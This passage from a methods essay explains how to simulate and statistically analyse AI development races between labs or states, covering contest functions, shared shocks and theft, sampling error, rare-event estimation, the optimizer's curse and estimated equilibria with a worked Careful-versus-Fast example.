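leader_wins = random() < 1 / (1 + exp(-lead / sigma))
```

When a state races against a pausing rival, the 15 percent risk it accepts also counts as 0.15 of extra capability, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*). A state that is behind can therefore cancel a lead of exactly 0.15 by racing alone, whatever the noise level.

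| Lead of 0.15 | *σ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states make the same choice | 82% | 68% |
| Only the laggard races | 50% | 50% |

More noise makes racing less attractive. In a winner-takes-all race between equals, a state should pause even if its rival races, provided the harm from a catastrophe exceeds a certain multiple of the value of a safe win. By Roussel and colleagues' formula, this multiple falls from 8.9 to 2.2 when *σ* rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

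The parameter *σ* measures how weakly a lead determines the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning in the formula always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence however large *σ* is. The model would need a third outcome, with its own probability and payoff, to represent the possibility that superintelligence cannot be built.

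The logistic formula is mathematically the same as a one-stage race with constant arrival rates. If each player's rate is e^(capability/*σ*), then *a*/(*a* + *b*) equals *P*. Capability in Roussel and colleagues' model therefore works like research speed rather than distance already covered. *Tournaments with a Standard* makes a similar connection by adding a random shock to the logarithm of each firm's effort.

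Gan uses the same kind of function with arrival dates in place of capabilities. Each month that a laboratory arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^0.075, so arriving a year ahead multiplies them by about 2.5. If a laboratory arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together, it has a 55 percent chance of winning commercial leadership, which can also go to a laboratory that did not arrive first. Gan does not estimate the 0.075 from past contests, but sets it so that three racing laboratories would each choose to spend half of their computing power on research.

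Roussel and colleagues' formula depends only on the difference between the players, so it gives a ten-stage lead the same value at any point in the race. In a staged race at equal speeds, the leader wins about 92 percent of the time when the players have 20 and 30 stages left, but only about 69 percent when they have 200 and 210 left. The effect of going Fast also depends on how many stages remain. When only the follower switches to Fast, the leader's odds fall by a factor of two with 2 and 3 stages left and by about twelve with 20 and 30 left, whereas the formula uses the same factor throughout. A contest function also produces no finishing date, so players cannot react to events during the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the model to a sequence of moves.

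### Shared shocks, copying and theft

So far, each player's luck has been independent of the other's. Real competitors often work on the same problem, buy the same chips and read the same papers, so their progress is likely to be correlated.

One reason the players' progress can be correlated is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. A program can represent this by drawing the difficulty once per run and applying it to both players. If the difficulty scales both arrival rates equally, it doesn't change the odds of winning, but it can still affect behaviour. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) discusses an earlier model by Choi in which one firm's early success helps its rival by showing that the first stage is easier than feared. Suppose the arrival rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1 for both firms. If one of them succeeds almost immediately,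 the chance that the problem is easy rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the rival's expected arrival rate from 0.25 to 0.34.

Shared luck can also protect a lead. Suppose two players' progress has the same growth and a noise of 1 per year, and one player is a unit ahead. The leader has a 69 percent chance of still being ahead after two years if their luck is independent, and a 94 percent chance if the correlation between their luck is 0.9. The chance rises because most shocks move both players together and leave the gap unchanged. The correlation does not change how uncertain each player's own progress is.

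Public breakthroughs have the same effect in the worked example. If a third of all breakthroughs are public and move both players forward one stage, the leader's chance of winning rises from 68.75 percent to about 76 percent (counting a tie as half a win). The leader gains because public breakthroughs bring both players closer to the finish without narrowing the gap between them.

Theft has the opposite effect, because it transfers progress from the player in front to the player behind. Suppose whenever a player's breakthrough leaves it in front, its rival has an even chance of stealing all of its results. The leader's chance in the worked example then falls to 59 percent. If theft always succeeds, it falls to 50 percent.

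Knowledge can also pass between competitors with the leader's consent. Grossman and Shapiro consider a leader that licenses its intermediate results to the follower, which puts both on the final stage at once. Leung and Kwok's *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers* has research effort spill over instead, so the leader's arrival rate changes when the follower begins its own research. Gan examines the extreme case in which all laboratories publish their capability findings immediately, so they share a single frontier and arrive together. He notes that in practice some research stays private, and a delayed release gives the publisher a head start.

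The program needs separate rules for these channels because a public breakthrough preserves a lead while a theft removes it, and a single correlation coefficient cannot represent that difference.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems help build their successors, progress speeds up further progress. Gan multiplies research productivity by e^(*ρF*), where *F* is a capability index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He sets *ρ* to ln 10. At full speed, a laboratory takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and 3 months to cover the second. A laboratory on the same path but three months behind would be halfway along the index when the leader finished.

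Gan's path is smooth, so luck doesn't affect it. In a staged race with random breakthroughs, feedback can magnify early luck. Suppose both players in the worked example start with the same arrival rate, and each breakthrough doubles the rate of the player that makes it. The table shows how the leader's chance of winning depends on who makes the first breakthrough.

| | Leader makes the first breakthrough | Follower makes the first breakthrough | Average |
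|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 87.5% | 50% | 68.75% |
| Each breakthrough doubles the player's own rate | 89% | 27% | 58% |

With feedback, the first breakthrough moves the leader's chance of winning by 62 percentage points instead of 37.5. Feedback also reduces the value of the leader's initial advantage, because a lucky follower can speed past the leader.

This last result depends on when the feedback begins. If the stage the leader has already completed also doubled its research rate, the leader starts the race twice as fast as the follower and wins 81 percent of the time. The same doubling rule can lower the leader's chance of winning from 69 percent to 58 percent or raise it to 81 percent, so a modeller who adds feedback should say whether the leader starts with faster research.

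If the leading laboratory sells access to its best system, the feedback can also reach competitors, who may use the system in their own research. A breakthrough by the leader then raises their arrival rates as well as its own. If the leader keeps the system for internal use, the breakthrough raises only its own rate. A program can represent the first case by making every player's rate depend on the leader's progress, and the second by making each player's rate depend on its own progress.

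### Signs of a badly chosen process

If a result changes with the length of the time step, the simulation may be flawed. Suppose a program moves laboratories A and B forward a year at a time, with yearly success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Both succeed in the same year in about 7 percent of races. If the program checks A first and stops when it finds a success, A wins 71 percent of races. If it checks B first, A wins 64 percent. With monthly steps, A wins 67.0 or 66.5 percent, close to the exact 66.7. Drawing the waiting times directly avoids the problem.

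Threshold crossings are more sensitive to the time step. A player with two units to go, growth of 1 per year and noise of 1 crosses the threshold after two years on average. A program that checks once a month gives an average of about 2.2 years, and one that checks once a year gives about 2.9, because progress may have crossed the threshold before the check. The simplest test for this error is to halve the time step and rerun the model.

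Another sign is that, with the same growth and noise, 39 percent of months would end with less progress than they began. This may be acceptable if the quantity is a firm's position relative to its rivals, but a laboratory does not usually lose results it already has. Replacing negative changes with zero removes the bad luck but keeps the good, which inflates average growth from 1 to 1.9 units per year with monthly steps and to about 8 with daily steps. A process that cannot go backwards, such as a count of breakthroughs, is better.

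A modeller should also check how often the player in front at the halfway point loses. In some models, this hardly ever happens. Companies in *Humans Are More Diverse* advance by fixed amounts, so a company that is half a step behind stays half a step behind as long as both make the same moves. Fixed advances may be reasonable in an experiment about safety choices, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how secure a lead is.

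*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, has several of these faults. It simulates five countries, but chance affects only their monthly changes in investment and whether a country with heavy losses drops out. In ten runs, the United States reached the threshold for domination every time, and India and Russia never did. The paper mentions the potential for sudden breakthroughs, but its equations include no random ones. The program also reported that −16 runs had no dominant country, which the paper attributes to a small bug in the count. The figure equals the ten runs minus 26 separate national victories.

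Leads that always vanish are just as suspicious. This can happen if theft always succeeds, if knowledge decays too fast, or if the noise is so large that the starting positions make no difference. If the leader in the worked example wins only half the time at equal speeds, the extra stage no longer gives it the intended advantage. Modelers need evidence from past races to decide whether a lead should survive 60 or 90 percent of the time, and to set the arrival rates and the spread.

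## Estimating expected payoffs from repeated runs

If two strategies are almost equally good, sampling error can determine which one has the higher estimated payoff. The modeller therefore needs to know how large the error is likely to be.

### The average and its standard error

The modeller fixes every player's strategy, simulates *n* independent runs, and records one player's payoff in each:

```
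for run = 1 to n:
    payoff[run] = simulate_race(strategies)   # new random numbers each time
average = mean(payoff)
standard_error = sd(payoff) / sqrt(n)
interval = average - 1.96 * standard_error to average + 1.96 * standard_error
```

The standard deviation *s* measures how much payoffs vary from run to run. The standard error, *s*/√*n*, is the typical size of the sampling error in the average. If the modeller repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the confidence intervals would contain the exact expected payoff.

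In the worked example, suppose that the leader is Careful. The follower then wins with probability 0.3125 if it is Careful too and 0.4752 if it goes Fast, so its exact expected payoffs are

Careful: 0.3125 × 95 + 0.6875 × 47.5 = 62.34

Fast: 0.4752 × 80 + 0.5248 × 47.5 = 62.94.

Fast has a higher expected payoff than Careful by 0.60. But a single run gives a payoff of 100, 50 or 0, so the payoffs vary far more than that, with standard deviations of 26.7 for Careful and 33.0 for Fast. After 1,000 runs of each, typical estimates would be 62.3 ± 1.7 for Careful and 62.9 ± 2.0 for Fast.

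The error in the average payoff shrinks slowly as runs are added, because errors in independent runs only partly cancel. The errors in *n* runs typically add up to √*n* times the error in one run, so dividing by *n* to get the average leaves an error 1/√*n* times that of one run. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs, and one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

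The standard error formula holds only if the runs are independent. A race that lasts 25 years counts as one observation, since each year depends on the ones before it. A common mistake is to spread the work over ten computers that all start from the same seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. They then produce the same runs, and the reported standard error is about a third of what it should be.

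### How many runs a comparison needs

If the modeller simulates each option *n* times with separate random numbers, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/*n*),

which comes to 42.4/√*n* for the follower's choice.

| Runs per option | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the options wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 8% |
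| 19,200 | 0.31 | 2.5% |
| 52,500 | 0.19 | less than 0.1% |

With 1,000 runs per option, a program that reports only the option with the higher estimated payoff would recommend Careful about a third of the time. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference shrinks to 0.60, the size of the gap, at about 19,200 runs per option. Even then, the interval for the difference excludes zero only about half the time, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below 0.60 as above it. To exclude zero nine times in ten, the modeller needs about 52,500 runs per option.

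A modeller does not normally know the gap in advance, so they usually estimate the standard deviations from a pilot batch, decide how small a difference would still matter, and calculate *n* from these. If a difference of less than 2 points would not affect any decision, 1,730 runs per option give a margin of 2, and the modeller can conclude that Careful and Fast are about equally good for the follower. The modeller should fix the number of runs before looking at the comparison, because adding runs until the interval excludes zero produces too many false differences.

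### Using the same random numbers for both options

Using the same random numbers for both options makes the comparison more precise. For each run, the program simulates the race once with a Careful follower and once with a Fast follower, and records the difference between the two payoffs. It then calculates the standard error from these differences.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, apply the technique to models of disease. They start from the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference between two outcomes *X* and *Y*:

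var(*X* − *Y*) = var(*X*) + var(*Y*) − 2 cov(*X*, *Y*).

The covariance, cov(*X*, *Y*), is positive if *X* and *Y* tend to be high in the same runs. Using the same random draws for both makes it positive, so the difference *X* − *Y* varies less.

In the worked example, going Fast shortens the follower's waiting times but does not change the leader's. A follower that wins a race when Careful therefore also wins it when Fast, given the same random numbers. The races fall into three groups:

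- In 52 percent of races, the follower loses either way. The Careful leader wins both times and the same accident draw applies, so the difference is exactly zero.
- In 31 percent, the follower wins either way, and going Fast only adds risk.
- In 16 percent, going Fast turns a loss into a win.

The choice makes no difference in the first group, but independent runs still add noise from it. If both races in a pair use the same random numbers throughout, the modeller needs about 9,100 pairs for a margin of 0.60, instead of 19,200 independent runs per option.

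Two simulations that start from the same seed can still fall out of step, because they may use the same random number for different purposes. Suppose the program draws two random numbers per breakthrough, one for its timing and one for who makes it, and then one for the accident when the race ends. If a race with a Careful follower ends after three breakthroughs, the seventh number determines whether there is an accident. If the race with a Fast follower continues to a fourth breakthrough, the seventh number sets its timing instead. Unless the program resets the seed for every run, all later races are out of step as well.

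Klein and colleagues solve this problem by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and moving every stream to a known position at each time step. A race simulation can do the same with separate streams for the leader's breakthroughs, the follower's breakthroughs, accidents and thefts.

The reduction in simulations depends on how much the two scenarios have in common. Klein and colleagues compared the technique with using a single shared stream in a model of deaths from bleeding after childbirth. They needed 38 times fewer simulations when a treatment reached 10 percent of women, but only 3 times fewer when it reached 90 percent. In their HIV model, the reduction for infections averted fell from 24-fold after five years to 1.4-fold after fifty, because the intervention eventually affected most of the population. The technique should likewise help most with a small policy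 change in a short race. In a long race where players react to every breakthrough, one early difference can change everything that follows, leaving the two scenarios with little luck in common.

### Calculating a step exactly

If the modeller can calculate the average result of a random step, the program can use that average instead of sampling the step. In the worked example, the accident draw comes last and its probabilities are known, so the program can stop when somebody wins and record the expected payoff, such as 95 for a Careful winner.

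The averages stay correct, but the payoffs vary less. The standard deviation falls from 26.7 to 22.0 for a Careful follower and from 33.0 to 16.2 for a Fast one. The drop is larger for the Fast follower because sampled accidents caused most of the variation in its payoff.

| Method | Runs per option for a 95% margin of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 19,200 |
| Same random numbers for breakthroughs only | 13,800 |
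| Same random numbers for breakthroughs and accidents | 9,100 |
| Independent runs, accident draw averaged out | 8,000 |
| Same random numbers, accident draw averaged out | 2,600 |

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* similarly combines calculation and sampling. Its evolutionary model uses formulas when neither player reacts to the other, and 10,000 simulated races per pairing when at least one does.

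*Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of an online simulation textbook, notes that these techniques reduce the error of the estimate but not the variability of the simulated process. A Fast follower in the worked example still faces a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe, whichever player causes it. A modeller who wants to show the range of possible outcomes should therefore use runs that keep the accident draw.

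### Rare catastrophes

The simplest estimate of a catastrophe's probability is the share of runs in which one occurs. If the true probability is *p*, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This shrinks as *p* gets smaller, but more slowly than *p* does. Relative to *p*, the error is

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)),

so, as *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) notes, the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*. For a standard error of one-tenth of the probability, a 1 percent catastrophe takes about 9,900 runs, and a catastrophe with a chance of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million.

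Comparing two small probabilities takes even more runs. Suppose one policy leads to catastrophe in 1.0 percent of races and another in 0.9 percent. Each policy needs about 72,000 independent runs before the 95 percent margin of error on the estimated difference is as small as the difference itself. If the safer policy prevents one catastrophe in ten and never causes a new one, running both policies with the same random numbers reduces this to about 3,800 pairs of runs, because the two outcomes differ in only one pair in a thousand.

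Plain sampling is likely to estimate the probability of a very rare event as zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts this as a substantial error, even though zero may look close to the true value. If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, 37 percent of batches of 1,000 runs contain no catastrophe, and the program reports a probability of zero with a standard error of zero. When *n* runs produce no catastrophe, it is better to report an upper limit of about 3/*n*. For 1,000 runs this limit is 0.3 percent, because a higher probability would produce at least one catastrophe more than 95 percent of the time.

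If a catastrophe depends on a single draw with a known probability, the program can average over the draw's possible outcomes instead of sampling one. If the catastrophe requires an unusual sequence of events, the modeller can use one of two methods that make the sequence more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards.

The first is importance sampling. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a coin that lands heads one time in 80. The program instead flips a coin that lands heads one time in 8 and counts each head as a tenth of a head. A thousand flips produce 125 heads on average, which count as 12.5 and give the correct probability of 1/80. The original coin would need about eleven times as many flips for the same precision.

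A race works the same way, except that the program adjusts several draws. Suppose that a catastrophe occurs only if a reckless follower with ten stages left beats a leader with two. At equal speeds, this happens in 12 races out of 2,048, or 0.59 percent. Plain sampling needs about 17,000 runs for a standard error of one-tenth of that figure. Importance sampling could proceed as follows:

1. The program gives each breakthrough to the follower with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The follower now wins 70 percent of the races.
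2. Each race starts with a weight of 1. The program multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.9 for every breakthrough by the follower and by 0.5/0.1 for every breakthrough by the leader.
3. The estimate is the total weight of the races that the follower wins, divided by the number of runs.

A win counts as 0.0028 if the leader made no breakthrough and as 0.014 if it made one. About 107 runs now give the same precision as 17,000 did before.

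Changing the odds too much makes the estimate unreliable. If the program gives the follower 99.9 percent of breakthroughs, the leader hardly ever makes one, although most comebacks under the original odds include one. The estimate remains correct on average, but 37 percent of batches of 100 runs contain no comeback in which the leader makes a breakthrough. In those batches, the estimated probability is about 0.1 percent, a sixth of the true value, and the standard error is also tiny. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a plausible-looking scheme can do much worse than ordinary Monte Carlo, so a modeller should first test the scheme on a case with a known answer.

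The second method, splitting, keeps the original odds and copies promising runs. In about 11 percent of races in the same example, the follower makes five breakthroughs before the leader makes two. The program could make ten copies of each of these races when the follower makes its fifth breakthrough, continue each copy with new random numbers, and give each comeback a weight of one tenth. Because the ten copies share the same history up to the split, the program should treat them as one observation when it calculates the standard error.

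Budde and colleagues explain that splitting works only if the rare event builds up through less rare steps. The program also needs a measure of how close a run is to the event. In a race, the number of stages the players have left is a natural measure, but if a catastrophe can strike without warning in any year, there is no useful point at which to copy the run.

### When a few runs dominate the average

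Rare events matter even more if their payoffs are extreme. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and a payoff of −1,000,000, which lowers the expected payoff by 100. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no catastrophe and miss this loss, while a batch with one catastrophe shows an average loss of 1,000 from it. In most batches, the standard error doesn't reflect this risk either, because the program calculates it from the same runs.

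Heavy-tailed payoffs are an extreme case, in which very large values are so common that the standard deviation can be infinite. They can arise from ordinary assumptions. Laboratories A and B, with arrival rates of 0.2 and 0.1, have a combined rate of 0.3 per year. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 today and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent per year until one of them succeeds. Its expected value when somebody wins is

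100 × 0.3/(0.3 − 0.2) = 300,

but its standard deviation is infinite, because the growth rate is more than half the arrival rate. The 1 percent of races that last longer than about 15 years supply 22 percent of the expected value. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as many runs instead of four. If the prize grew at 30 percent per year, its expected value would be infinite too, and the average would never settle.

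The program prints a standard error even in these cases, since any finite set of runs has a finite standard deviation. A modeller can detect the problem by checking how much of the total payoff comes from the largest few runs, and whether the standard deviation keeps rising with more runs. Discarding the largest runs would hide the problem and bias the average. It is better to check whether the assumption that produces the extreme values is reasonable. If the prize stops growing after 20 years, its expected value falls from 300 to 273, and its standard deviation is a manageable 437.

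Even with bounded payoffs, the usual interval is an approximation, because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, point out that the theorem behind this assumption guarantees nothing for a finite number of runs. They use bounds that hold for any number, as long as the modeller knows the range of the payoffs. If payoffs span a range *c* and the game has *K* of them to estimate, then

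*n* = *c*² ln(2*K*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

runs per combination of strategies bring all the estimates within *ε* of their exact values at once, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

The worked example has eight payoffs, one for each player in each of the four combinations of Careful and Fast, with a range of 100. To estimate all eight within 0.3 with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 320,000 runs per combination. A version that uses the payoffs' actual variances requires about 200,000, and the bell-curve approximation about 130,000. The number of runs the formula requires grows slowly with the size of the game, so a thousand times as many payoffs would require slightly more than twice as many runs per combination. The formula does not apply if the payoffs have no upper or lower limit.

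### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A modeller who simulates several strategies or policies will usually report the one with the highest average payoff. That average tends to overstate its expected payoff, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its runs were lucky. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Reporting the higher of two estimated payoffs overstates the expected payoff on average, even in the follower's choice between Careful and Fast. With 1,000 independent runs per option, the higher estimate averages 63.23. The true expected payoff of the option the program picks averages 62.75, which is below Fast's because the program sometimes picks Careful. The reported payoff is therefore 0.48 too high on average, nearly as much as the gap between the two options.

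The bias grows with the number of options. If 30 policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the best-looking policy appears about 2 points better than it is. The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced values.

| Distance between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Average overestimate of the chosen option, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
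|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their original paper had given the overestimate at a distance of 1 as only 0.22 because of an error in their simulation. A reader at a consulting firm noticed the error.

The curse can also build up within a race. If a player may change speed after every breakthrough, a program can estimate the value of each speed at each position, pick the speed with the higher estimate, and use that estimate to value earlier positions. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes this problem in decision trees, where picking the better-looking option at every branch makes the whole tree look too valuable. The choices may still be sensible given the information available, but the bias is upward at every position, so averaging over positions does not remove it.

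A related problem is that a strategy tuned on a fixed set of runs can suit the random draws in those runs and do worse in others. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data better than new data. Using the same random numbers for every option makes the comparison more precise but does not prevent overfitting to those numbers.

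The simplest remedy is to choose the option with one set of runs and estimate its payoff with another. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends an independent calculation like this for settings chosen by a noisy search. In the follower's case, the new estimate would average 62.75, the true average value of the chosen option. The modeller should base the reported estimate only on the new runs, since combining them with the old ones brings back part of the bias. If the modeller re-estimates five leading policies and then picks the best, estimating the winner's payoff requires another new set of runs.

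*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. New runs estimate the value of the chosen option, which averages 62.75 in the example, not the value of the best available option, which is 62.94. The difference of about 0.20 is the average loss from sometimes choosing the wrong option, and only a more accurate first comparison can reduce it.

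Smith and Winkler instead propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value the modeller expected beforehand. If the policies' true values vary around 62 with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error is also 1, an estimate of 65 becomes 63.5. This is useful when runs are too slow to repeat, but it requires an assumption about how much the policies really differ. For a fast race model, new runs are safer, but they correct only for luck in the draws. A policy that came first because the model used a wrong arrival rate will look just as good in the new runs.

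## Finding the players' strategies when payoffs are estimates

To forecast what players will do, a modeller must find strategies that are best replies to each other, usually from estimated payoffs. A small error in one estimate can change a player's predicted strategy and therefore the forecast risk of catastrophe.

### Solving the worked example

The worked example is small enough to solve exactly. With 2 and 3 stages left, a Careful leader beats a Fast follower with probability 0.5248, so it expects

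0.5248 × 95 + 0.4752 × 40 = 68.86,

where 95 is its payoff from a Careful win and 40 its payoff from losing to a Fast winner. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Leader expects | Follower expects | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 80.16 | 62.34 | 5% |
| Careful | Fast | 68.86 | 62.94 | 12.1% |
| Fast | Careful | 74.18 | 49.86 | 17.3% |
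| Fast | Fast | 67.50 | 52.50 | 20% |

The leader does better by being Careful whatever the follower does. Against a Careful leader, the follower does slightly better by going Fast. The only equilibrium is therefore a Careful leader and a Fast follower. The risk of catastrophe in this equilibrium is 0.5248 × 5% + 0.4752 × 20% = 12.1%.

This forecast depends on the follower's preference for Fast, which is worth only 0.60. If sampling error reverses it, the model reports that both players are Careful and that the risk is 5 percent. The leader's preference can also flip, because its advantage from being Careful against a Fast follower is only 1.36. If a modeller simulates each combination 1,000 times with independent runs, the estimated payoffs lead to roughly these results:

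| Equilibrium of the estimated game | Share of batches | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| Careful leader, Fast follower (correct) | 54% | 12.1% |
| Both Careful | 26% | 5% |
| Both Fast | 13% | 20% |
| Both Careful and both Fast are equilibria | 7% | 5% or 20% |

With 1,000 runs, the modeller can estimate the risk of catastrophe for any one pair of strategies to within two or three percentage points. The much larger errors in the table come from picking the wrong pair as the equilibrium. With 10,000 runs per pair, the modeller finds the correct equilibrium about 92 percent of the time.

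The number of research stages can change the equilibrium even if the modeller calculates every payoff exactly. The next table uses the same speeds and values. Each cell shows the leader's expected payoff first, then the follower's.

| Leader's and follower's choices | 1 and 1 stages | 4 and 6 stages | 20 and 30 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, Careful | 71.3, 71.3 | 82.9, 59.6 | 91.4, 51.1 |
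| Careful, Fast | 62.0, 67.0 | 68.5, 63.2 | 67.9, 63.5 |
| Fast, Careful | 67.0, 62.0 | 76.8, 45.5 | 79.9, 40.1 |
| Fast, Fast | 60.0, 60.0 | 69.8, 50.2 | 77.0, 43.0 |
| Equilibrium | Both Careful | Both Fast | Both Fast |
| Risk of catastrophe | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Extra speed helps the follower more in the longer races, so the follower chooses Fast, and the leader then chooses Fast to protect its lead. Both would have higher expected payoffs if both chose Careful.

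The switch happens early. The race with 4 and 6 stages splits every stage of the original example in two. If each half takes half as long, the average amount of work is the same, but the forecast risk rises from 12.1 to 20 percent. A modeller who doesn't know whether the leader needs two large breakthroughs or four smaller ones cannot tell which forecast is right.

### What an estimated equilibrium guarantees

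Computer scientists use the term "empirical game-theoretic analysis" for the study of games through a simulator. The modeller chooses a few strategies for each player, simulates every combination, and looks for equilibria in the table of average payoffs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows how far an equilibrium found this way can be from a true one. The paper measures the distance by regret, the most a player could gain by changing only its own strategy. At an exact equilibrium, every player's regret is zero.

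Suppose that every estimated payoff is within *ε* of its true value. Then no player's true regret exceeds 2*ε* at an equilibrium of the estimated game. To see why, let *u* be a player's true payoff and *û* its estimate. Let *s* be the estimated equilibrium, and *s*′ the same combination after that player switches to another strategy. Then

*u*(*s*′) ≤ *û*(*s*′) + *ε*, because the estimate is within *ε*;

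*û*(*s*′) ≤ *û*(*s*), because *s* is an equilibrium of the estimated game;

*û*(*s*) ≤ *u*(*s*) + *ε*, because the estimate is within *ε*.

Together these give *u*(*s*′) ≤ *u*(*s*) + 2*ε*, so switching gains the player at most 2*ε*.

By the same argument, no player's regret in the estimated game exceeds 2*ε* at a true equilibrium. A modeller who lists every combination with an estimated regret of up to 2*ε* therefore misses no true equilibrium. The list may include some combinations that are not equilibria, but their true regret is at most 4*ε*.

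The guarantee limits how much a player can lose by following the wrong strategy, but it does not limit the error in the forecast risk. In the worked example, the formula from Cousins and colleagues requires about 29,000 runs per combination to bring all eight payoffs within 1 of their true values with 95 percent confidence. Any equilibrium of the estimated game then has a true regret of at most 2. A Careful leader and a Fast follower have a true regret of 0 and a 12.1 percent risk of catastrophe. The regret is 0.60 and the risk 5 percent if both are Careful, and 1.36 and 20 percent if both are Fast. All three combinations satisfy the guarantee.

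Cousins and colleagues extend the guarantee to any property of a game that changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the payoff error, such as the players' total payoff under given strategies. The risk of catastrophe at equilibrium does not meet this condition, because it jumps when a player's preferred strategy changes. If losing to a safe winner were worth 53.9 instead of 50, the follower would be almost indifferent between Careful and Fast. The estimated risk could then be either 5 or 12 percent, even with a million runs.

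Sampling can also produce equilibria that do not exist in the true game. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with 100 random auction games, each with 27 combinations of strategies. With 100 runs per combination, many combinations wrongly appear to be approximate equilibria, and these steadily disappear as the number of runs rises to 1,000.

The 2*ε* bound is often pessimistic. In another of the survey's auctions, 20 runs per combination guarantee only that the payoffs are within about 5.6 of the truth. The survey therefore also uses the bootstrap, which estimates regret from the recorded runs:

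1. For each combination, the program draws 20 payoffs at random from the 20 recorded ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. It builds a new payoff table from these draws and calculates the regret of the original equilibrium in it.
3. It repeats this many times. In the survey's example, the average regret is 0.24, and 95 percent of the values are below 0.72. The true regret is 0.01.

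A race modeller can also solve each resampled game and record its risk of catastrophe. If the risk jumps between, say, 5, 12 and 20 percent, the forecast is fragile. This check is less reliable when catastrophes are rare, because if none of the original runs contains a catastrophe, none of the resamples will either. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn more generally that the bootstrap can be overly optimistic when results are skewed or contain outliers.

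A modeller can rule out some combinations after very few runs and spend the rest on closer comparisons. If the leader is Fast and the follower Careful, for example, the leader could gain almost 6 by switching. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, found a mistake in an earlier rule for when to stop sampling a combination. The rule's guarantee covered exact equilibria of the estimated game but not approximate ones, which matter because some games have no exact equilibrium unless players randomise. Their corrected rules sometimes needed only half as many runs as a method that keeps sampling each payoff until its estimate is accurate enough.

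These guarantees apply only to the strategies the modeller simulated. If the table omits a better strategy for a player, that player's true regret is larger than the analysis shows. The most obvious omissions from the worked example are strategies that change during the race.

### Strategies that react during the race

Suppose now that the players see every breakthrough, and after each one, a Careful player can switch to Fast. It cannot switch back, and if it wins after switching, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, no matter when it switched.

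Backward induction solves this version by starting at the end of the race. When both players have one stage left, the choice is the same as in the one-stage race, so both stay Careful and expect 71.25. This value becomes the payoff for reaching that position. The modeller then solves the positions one breakthrough earlier and continues back to the start. The table shows the results for positions where neither player has gone Fast.

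| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Careful | Careful | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 1 and 2 | Careful | Careful | 83.1 | 59.4 |
| 2 and 1 | Careful | Careful | 59.4 | 83.1 |
| 2 and 2 | Careful | Careful | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 1 and 3 | Careful | Fast | 83.1 | 54.5 |
| 2 and 3 | Careful | Careful | 77.2 | 62.9 |

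The follower now starts Careful and goes Fast only if the leader makes the first breakthrough. After going Fast, it wins only if it makes the next three breakthroughs, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the risk of catastrophe on this path is 8.2 percent. If the follower makes the first breakthrough, both players stay Careful and the risk is 5 percent. The overall risk is about 6.6 percent, compared with 12.1 percent when players commit at the start.

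The follower in this example takes more risk after it falls further behind, a pattern that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports among experimental players. Stafford and colleagues find the reverse for moderately hostile states, where the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Whether falling behind leads a player to take more or less risk depends on the rules and payoffs, so a modeller should derive the reaction from them.

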